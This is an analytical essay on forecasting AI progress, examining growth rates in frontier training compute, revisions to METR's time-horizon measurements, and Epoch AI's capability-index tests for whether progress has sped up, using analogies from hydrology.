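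The growth rate for language models can also mislead forecasters. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but much of this growth was catching up with larger systems in other fields. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they had caught up, around mid-2020.

In the latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4 to 6 times a year.

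### A fast regime or a bad sample?

OpenAI measured the growth rate fairly well for the period it studied. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months using 31 systems from about the same years. But the interval extends to 6.2 months, so the data from those years can't rule out the slower rate that came later.

Most of the difference could come from counting a one-time jump as part of the steady growth rate. If compute doubled every 5.7 months throughout, and the largest companies also made a single hundredfold jump in scale before October 2017, steady growth over 61 months would give 10.7 doublings and the jump would add 6.6. A forecaster who compared only the start and end of the period would find 17.3 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. A trend line fitted across Alaska's 1976 temperature jump is misleading for the same reason.

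Sevilla and colleagues also favour treating large models as a separate group, mainly because a sudden change in funding explains the split and because the single fast trend stopped holding after 2017. A company can raise a small research budget a hundredfold once, but not every couple of years.

Some of the slowdown was probably real, though. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, a frontier trend with a break around 2018 fitted better than a single exponential in all 1,000 resamples, with or without the AlphaGo systems. Researchers may have been able to scale up quickly at first because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, then slowed once they needed dedicated clusters. Epoch isn't confident in this explanation. Long-term persistence could also produce a few fast years by chance, and the record is too short to rule that out.

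The 3.4-month figure was therefore a reasonable description of five unusual years, but a poor estimate of a lasting growth rate.

Lyzhov's slowdown didn't last either. This can be checked by forecasting GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, from the compute of GPT-3 in May 2020. The table uses growth rates that forecasters could have estimated from data up to about mid-2020:

| Assumed growth | Forecast for March 2023 (operations) |
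|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 6.9-fold a year (frontier models, 2010–2020) | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.2-fold a year (notable models, 2010–2020) | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Doubling every 24 months (the stall after 2017) | 8 × 10²³ |
| *GPT-4, as estimated by Epoch AI* | *2 × 10²⁵* |

OpenAI's rate gives a forecast 15 times too high, and extending the stall gives one 25 times too low. The two rates estimated from a decade of data each give a forecast within a factor of four of the actual value. This supports Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer histories give better forecasts, at least when the recent data contain an outlier as extreme as AlphaGo Zero.

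The growth rate recommended in 2024 has since passed a small out-of-sample test. The largest model at the time was Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, which was trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, the largest model would use 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶.

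### What the error cost

Someone who trusted the 3.4-month doubling time in October 2017 would have expected about 32 doublings by December 2026. A six-month doubling time gives about 18. The difference of 14 doublings is a factor of about 16,000 in training compute.

AlphaGo Zero used roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, so the faster rate implies a training run of about 10³³ operations today. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of its maximum speed, the data centre would take almost 60,000 years to finish the run.

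Even the slower rate gives too high a forecast when it starts from AlphaGo Zero: 7 × 10²⁸ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷. The remaining factor of 50 comes from starting at an outlier. Growth from GPT-3 to the post's estimate amounts to 12 doublings in about six years, or one every six months. A forecaster therefore needs a typical starting point as well as the right growth rate.

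### A forecast band for 2030

The random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond tested on technology costs can also give a range for future compute. In their notation, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (t + t²/m)

Here t is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes, and K is the typical random variation in a year's growth, measured in natural logarithms. In their tests, the average squared error was about twice what this formula gives. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast beyond about 11 years.

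If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year for four years, until the end of 2030, the central forecast is 5⁴, or 625, times today's level. With a forecast horizon of t = 4 years and m = 6 years of data since 2020, t + t²/m is 4 + 16/6, or about 6.7.

The hardest part is choosing K. The few record-setting models since GPT-3 suggest a K of about 0.25, which would mean 3.9- to 6.4-fold growth in a typical year. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only five models. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have noisier progress. For something that grows fivefold a year, their two fitted curves give K values of about 0.7 and 1.2. Both values are extrapolations, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their sample, improved only about half as fast on a log scale.

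| Assumption about noise | 95% range for growth by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| K = 0.25 | 180- to 2,200-fold |
| K = 0.25, with the squared error doubled as in the tests | 100- to 3,700-fold |
| K = 0.7 | 18- to 22,000-fold |

The second row seems the most reasonable if the growth rate stays the same. (It is still slightly too narrow, because estimating K from only a few years adds further uncertainty.)

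But the 2018 forecast shows how much depends on that condition. For five years of data and a horizon of just over nine years, the same formula allows an error of about 12-fold in either direction if K is 0.25, and about 1,100-fold if K is 0.7. The actual error, by the outside estimate for 2026, was about 800,000-fold. The formula accounts for random variation around a constant growth rate and for uncertainty in estimating that rate, but not for a forecaster mistaking a one-off jump for part of the rate. Farmer and Lafond did include technologies whose trends broke, and found that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That finding describes the average across technologies, so it offers little reassurance to someone forecasting a single one.

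### What could change the growth rate

Forecasters know more about the causes of growth in compute than about most trends in AI, so they can partly meet Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's demand for a mechanism. These are recent estimates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5× |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× |
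| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× |

Spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth on a log scale, since the second and third rows multiply to 5.2. It has grown faster than before. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

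Growth of 3.5-fold a year can't continue for long. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million in 2025, and at that rate a frontier run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that spending keeps tripling every year, it will reach $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of current US GDP.

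Spending has shown little sign of slowing so far. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they must draw on savings or outside money, so further growth depends on investors. According to Epoch AI, the trends in scale and cost appear set to continue through 2030. The arithmetic above makes that look optimistic for the end of the decade, though not for the next year or two.

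The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds that signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If the world's total capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year and training runs grow fivefold, the largest run's share of the total doubles every year.

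That share could still rise. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, while the rest went to experiments and other research. But using all of it for one final run would be a one-time tenfold increase, equal to about 17 months of growth at the present rate, and would leave nothing for the experiments that make a large run worthwhile.

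Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because the resulting model is based on old chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would slow from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold (5 divided by 1.4). Epoch attributes about a third of past growth to longer runs, which would imply a larger slowdown, to about 2.9-fold. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster.

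OpenAI's computing capacity used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, tripling each year. Tripling for another five years would require about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States. The company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, growth would slow to 2.5-fold a year.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so forecasters can see some changes coming, much as a hydrologist can allow for a planned dam. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the record will have taken about 11 months to double from its present level. Developers can still exceed the capacity of the largest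 site by spreading a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google and OpenAI spread runs this way for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

### When training compute stops meaning the same thing

Developers can also change how they use compute. They first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then improve its behaviour (post-training). Until recently, pretraining typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models learn to work through problems at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

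This made a smaller pretraining run more attractive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods can reduce pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. To illustrate, a developer could replace $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and $2 million. GPT-5 was probably the first main model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Had it followed the earlier pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

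Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months at that rate, and could then grow only as fast as the total budget. The higher estimate for the largest models of 2026 is consistent with a return to growth.

The episode also showed that training compute for state-of-the-art models and for the largest training runs, which had looked like a single trend, can grow at different rates. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 did, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. A forecaster who wants to predict capabilities needs the trend for state-of-the-art models, but people usually quote the one for the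 largest runs.

Running models for users, called inference, also uses chips that could otherwise go to training. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. It is also unclear what counts as training compute. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, an analyst has to decide whether to count the large model's compute too.

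### Estimates from outside the companies

OpenAI's 2018 chart relied on results that came with enough information to estimate their compute. Leading developers now usually keep those details secret, so outsiders have to estimate compute from hardware, spending, training time or performance. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, but labels the figure low-precision because it comes from benchmark scores. Using such an estimate to study how compute affects benchmark scores is partly circular.

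Estimates of a company's total computing capacity are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its research lab, cloud customers and other products.

Missing information makes a recent slowdown especially hard to detect. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, which would mean the record had not grown since July 2025. The outside estimate for Mythos 5 is 2.6 times higher, which would mean growth had continued but more slowly than fivefold a year. If that estimate is too low by a factor of two, most of the apparent slowdown disappears.

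## METR's time horizon: a trend whose measuring instrument keeps changing

Training compute is counted in arithmetic operations, a unit that hasn't changed since 2012, even if outsiders have to guess how many a company used. AI ability has no natural unit, so anyone who wants to plot it over time has to invent one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known one, the time horizon, in March 2025. It has since changed its tasks twice, as well as its testing software and curve-fitting, so part of any change in the trend may come from how METR measures ability.

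### From task times to a trend line

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) starts from the finding that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI agent can do it. Agents often have the skill for each step but fail to carry out many steps in a row.

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and are paid to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.

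Each model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, which gives the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly the values METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The curve predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

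Finally, METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out, plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The even odds of success apply to tasks of that length as a group, not to each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced insider would often be faster.

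### Seven months, then four

The original version used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53 others, for a total of 228. It also switched to different testing software and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Many people now quote a doubling time of about four months, which comes from this version but covers only models since 2023. METR gives these doubling times in days:

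| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(The top right figure uses old estimates for the models before 2023, because METR didn't retest them.)

The estimated doubling time fell from seven months to four because the newer fit starts later and uses new tasks. Starting the fit in 2023 raises the rate from 1.9 to 2.2 doublings per year, and using the new tasks raises it to 2.8. About 60% of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from the change of tasks, along with small differences in which models METR included.

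The two models with the largest revisions show how this happens. The time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5, released 21 months later, rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time between these two models therefore fell from 5.2 months on the old tasks to 3.6 on the new ones, although neither model had changed.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offers a likely reason why GPT-4's estimate moved so far. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian dropped that assumption for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a slight change in the tasks can greatly change a model's horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes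 to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Some of the speed-up still seems real. The old tasks also show faster growth since 2024, and the range where difficulty is flat can't explain the latest part of the speed-up, which happened entirely above that range. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months.

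*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, interprets version 1.1 as showing that time horizons are growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. The same argument applies to the one-time jump in training budgets around 2016.

METR had better evidence about the effect of its change than historians have for the Nile. A new way of measuring flow was one possible cause of the drop at Aswan, but historians have no years measured both ways. METR tested many of the same models on both sets of tasks, and five of them with both sets of software, so it could show that the software accounted for only a small part of the revisions.

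### Running out of long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. The original suite was even less able to measure long time horizons, since the tasks that mattered most to its estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

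In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks were that long. A model with an even chance on each of five tasks will pass four or five of them 19% of the time, so a lucky run is hard to distinguish from a much longer horizon. The interval covers 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the January rate. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

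With so few long tasks, the shape of the fitted curve also matters more. Until March 2026, METR's method included a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians often use such penalties to avoid overfitting, but this one made every curve too shallow, so a strong model's curve fell to 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

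METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve shallower. Without them, the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

METR also calculated the effect of other defensible choices:

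| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| A different curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Down about 30% for the best models, but possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |

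The second row mostly reflects five public tasks in AI research engineering, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. The last row is the most worrying because the errors are large. METR's analysis suggests that one in five of its estimated task lengths is off by more than a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated.

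Corrections can also raise the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted people's failed attempts as well as their successes, which raised horizons by 28–47%. If some experts give up on a task, using only the successful times makes the task look easier than it is.

The doubling time is much more stable, and moved by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. This is to be expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a log scale without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length does change the slope. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon doubles 8.4 times in three years. If METR had overstated the length of its longest tasks twofold relative to its shortest, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be about 149 days. ErnestScribbler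 couldn't test for one bias of this kind, which would arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

### Reading a flood above the highest measurement

Hydrologists face a limit much like METR's ceiling. A typical river gauge records only the water level. To convert level to flow, hydrologists measure the flow directly on different days and fit a *rating curve* to the results. It often has the form Q = cHᵇ, where Q is the flow and H is the depth above a reference level. Big floods are rare and dangerous to measure, so the flow of the largest flood on record often comes from extending the curve beyond the highest direct measurement.

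Suppose the highest flow measured at a gauge is 100 cubic metres a second, at a depth of 3 metres. At 2 metres, the curve gives 54 cubic metres a second with b = 1.5 and 44 with b = 2, and a few rough measurements might not be enough to tell which is right. For a flood 6 metres deep, the first curve gives 283 and the second gives 400. Both may be wrong, because a river that overtops its banks spreads across the flood plain, where the old relationship between level and flow no longer holds.

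A horizon above 16 hours comes from the extended part of METR's curve, and it depends on the form of the curve for the same reason. The relationship may even change at longer task lengths, as the relationship between a river's level and its flow changes once the water rises over the banks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, whereas a month-long software project often divides into smaller pieces. If agents can divide long projects among themselves, their success rate may fall much more slowly with task length beyond a few weeks, and a curve fitted to short tasks would miss the change. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

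Hydrologists have an advantage in extending the curve because the shape of the channel and the physics of flowing water constrain how it can continue. An engineer can survey the flood plain and calculate the rest of the curve. No comparable theory describes how an agent's success depends on task length. A model's horizon also depends on which tasks METR chooses, whereas a river at a given level has one true flow.

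A reading beyond the calibrated range is best treated as a bound, as METR did when it reported "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview. A forecaster who enters that result as exactly 16 hours and refits the trend line will find a false slowdown if the true figure was 30 hours.

### Longer tasks and a 3.6-month doubling

METR next responded by adding longer tasks. It published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6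 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Both news accounts give four months as the doubling time in the original chart, but the original figure was seven months. The four-month figure comes from version 1.1 and covers a shorter period. It is the better comparison for the new figure of 3.6 months, which is little different. 3.6 months is about 110 days, within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023.

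This agreement is mildly reassuring, because the models are newer and the tasks are longer. But the 3.6-month figure spans the old and new task sets, so a mismatch between them would affect the slope. A mismatch could easily arise by accident. Timing one person on a 40-hour task means paying an expert for a week, and METR needs several people to average out their differences, so the chart depends more on estimated times as tasks get longer. Random errors in these estimates partly cancel out, but a shared tendency to overestimate how long the longer tasks take would not.

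### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a forecast that serves as an out-of-sample test of the older trend. On January 14, 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the growth rate since 2019, the longest horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

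Seven weeks later Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked "much too conservative". Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later, and now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours.

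The 12-hour estimate alone was weak evidence for such a large revision. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included the roughly six hours the old trend would have predicted. Cotra gave better reasons. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Outside METR's suite, agents had also written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. As with Cobb's rainfall records for the Nile, evidence from outside the series helped to interpret a doubtful change within it.

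The results so far fall between the two forecasts. This table starts from the original estimate for Opus 4.5, 4.8 hours in late November 2025, and extends each growth rate to the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Forecast (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 20 |
| 165 days | Since 2023, old tasks | 26 |
| 131 days | Since 2023, new tasks | 40 |
| 109 days | Since 2024, old tasks | 62 |
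| 89 days | Since 2024, new tasks | 112 |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the rate since 2023 on the new tasks gave the most accurate forecast, and the long-run trend gave about half the correct figure. Cotra's original 80th percentile was close. The later guess of 100 hours looks too high, although the year isn't over and Cotra was forecasting for different tasks from the ones METR used in November.

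In this case, recent data gave a better forecast than a longer history. The reverse was true for compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so neither result justifies a general rule. Forecasters who expected a sudden speed-up have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and having thought that such progress might look like an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

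### Work that needs judgment

Even a correct time horizon for METR's tasks may be a poor guide to how well models do other work. Most of the tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether they were done correctly. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models directly on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found evidence of a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify.

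METR's November update included tasks of a different kind. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged the designs. None was useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tests and said the results weren't surprising.

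METR had warned of this gap for some time. Its first paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR has also stopped depending on the horizon alone. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September on five demanding tasks, including one on reasoning about conceptual arguments.

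How much this matters to a forecast depends on whether AI's judgment lags by a fixed time or is improving more slowly. If the horizon on judgment-heavy work is a tenth of the horizon on checkable work but doubles just as fast, it will reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, or about a year at the current rate. If it doubles half as fast, the gap will keep widening, and METR's trend will be a poor guide to when AI can take over research. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differ widely in length, which favours a fixed delay. But the November tests gave a verdict of "not useful" at a single date, which can't show how fast the designs are improving.

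### Naam's comparison with work inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam goes further and argues that the exponential charts are badly misleading about both current ability and future growth. Naam uses data on how agents perform on real work at two AI companies, taken from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) and Google's documentation for a Gemini 4 model. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes.

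OpenAI's data do show that real work is much harder than the benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. In September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system for well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents may complete some of those longer tasks and still fail at about half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

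The factor of 133 is probably too large. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons. METR didn't measure it, and it is hard to reconcile with METR's own results. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, and its curve is as shallow as that of Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is about four hours, or 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap at 50% is similar, because 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests an internal 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Naam's own comparison for matching models gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are closer to 20 than to 133.

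Naam lists three objections that critics have raised: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The third could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks people give to agents can't be done, whatever their length, because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 0.6, this alone cuts the 80% horizon tenfold, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. OpenAI's low success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that impossible tasks aren't the whole explanation, but they are a good reason to compare horizons at 50%.

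The gap also widens because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's researchers know their own code. A job that takes an insider two hours might take METR's contractors a day, so the same agent would have a shorter horizon if the company timed its own researchers.

A constant 20-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 16 months at the current rate without changing the trend. Naam's second claim is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This claim is more important because, if the slower growth continues, the benchmark trend is the wrong one for forecasting real work.

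Four months is only about one doubling time, so it is too early to say. The tasks also changed over the year. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. People tend to delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which holds down the success rate even among tasks of the same length. OpenAI could remove this effect by running each new model on a fixed sample of past research tasks, much as METR ran old models on its new suite.

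## Capability indices: testing whether progress has sped up

Running every new model on the same tasks makes old and new models comparable, but only while the tasks stay hard enough. The best models get nearly everything right on most AI benchmarks after one to three years, and after that the scores can't show further progress. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. Forecasters have used the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to test whether AI progress has sped up.

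### One scale from many benchmarks

The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI estimates all of them together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores under this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The curve has the same shape as METR's, with capability in place of task length. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, D, scores 50%. If D is 140 and α is 0.2, a model at 130 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 88%, and one at 170 scores 99.8%. The benchmark hardly distinguishes between models above about 160.

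Two benchmarks can be linked through the models that have taken both. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam for a mathematics competition. GPT-5 got 91% on the practice exam and 27% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. A chain of overlapping tests like these can compare a weak model from 2023 with GPT-5, which no single test can do. An early version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

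The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so 20 points is the progress between those two models. A point at the top of the scale may not represent as much progress as a point at the bottom. That depends on the logistic formula and on how well the benchmarks overlap. If the newest benchmarks stretch the top of the scale, steady progress will look like a speed-up.

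Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an early version of the index and 147 in the version from summer 2026. The difference equals more than two months of progress at the recent rate.

### Epoch's April 2026 study

Epoch AI tested for a speed-up on four metrics:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index, with a result for GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022.
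- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from version 1.1.
- A mathematics index, which Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks with a similar formula.
- An index built in much the same way from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric, where y is the score and t is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
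|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A possible jump and a possible new slope |
| Line with an optional bend | Two connected slopes if BIC favours them | A possible new slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
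| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Growth in proportion to progress so far |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is already a logarithm, so the single line represents ordinary exponential growth.

They then compared the curves with an *expanding-window* test. They fitted each curve to the data up to an early cutoff, measured its errors on later models, then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. The earliest cutoffs ranged from January 2024 for the time horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after each cutoff.

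This test is well designed. It resembles the one Luke and colleagues ran on flood records, but uses many cutoffs instead of one. Epoch repeated its test on four versions of the data: only models that set a record, only the main releases from three large companies, the best score on each day, and a daily series that rises smoothly between records. The smooth version guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

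Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single linear trend from 2023 onward. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

A single line fitted the WeirdML data best, so there was no sign of a speed-up. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

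### What thirteen record-setters are worth

In the scores Epoch AI published in summer 2026, 13 reasoning models had set a record, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Ten non-reasoning models had also set a record, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. A fitted line rises by 14.2 points a year for the reasoning models and 6.4 for the non-reasoning models, which matches Epoch's rounded figures of 14 and 6.

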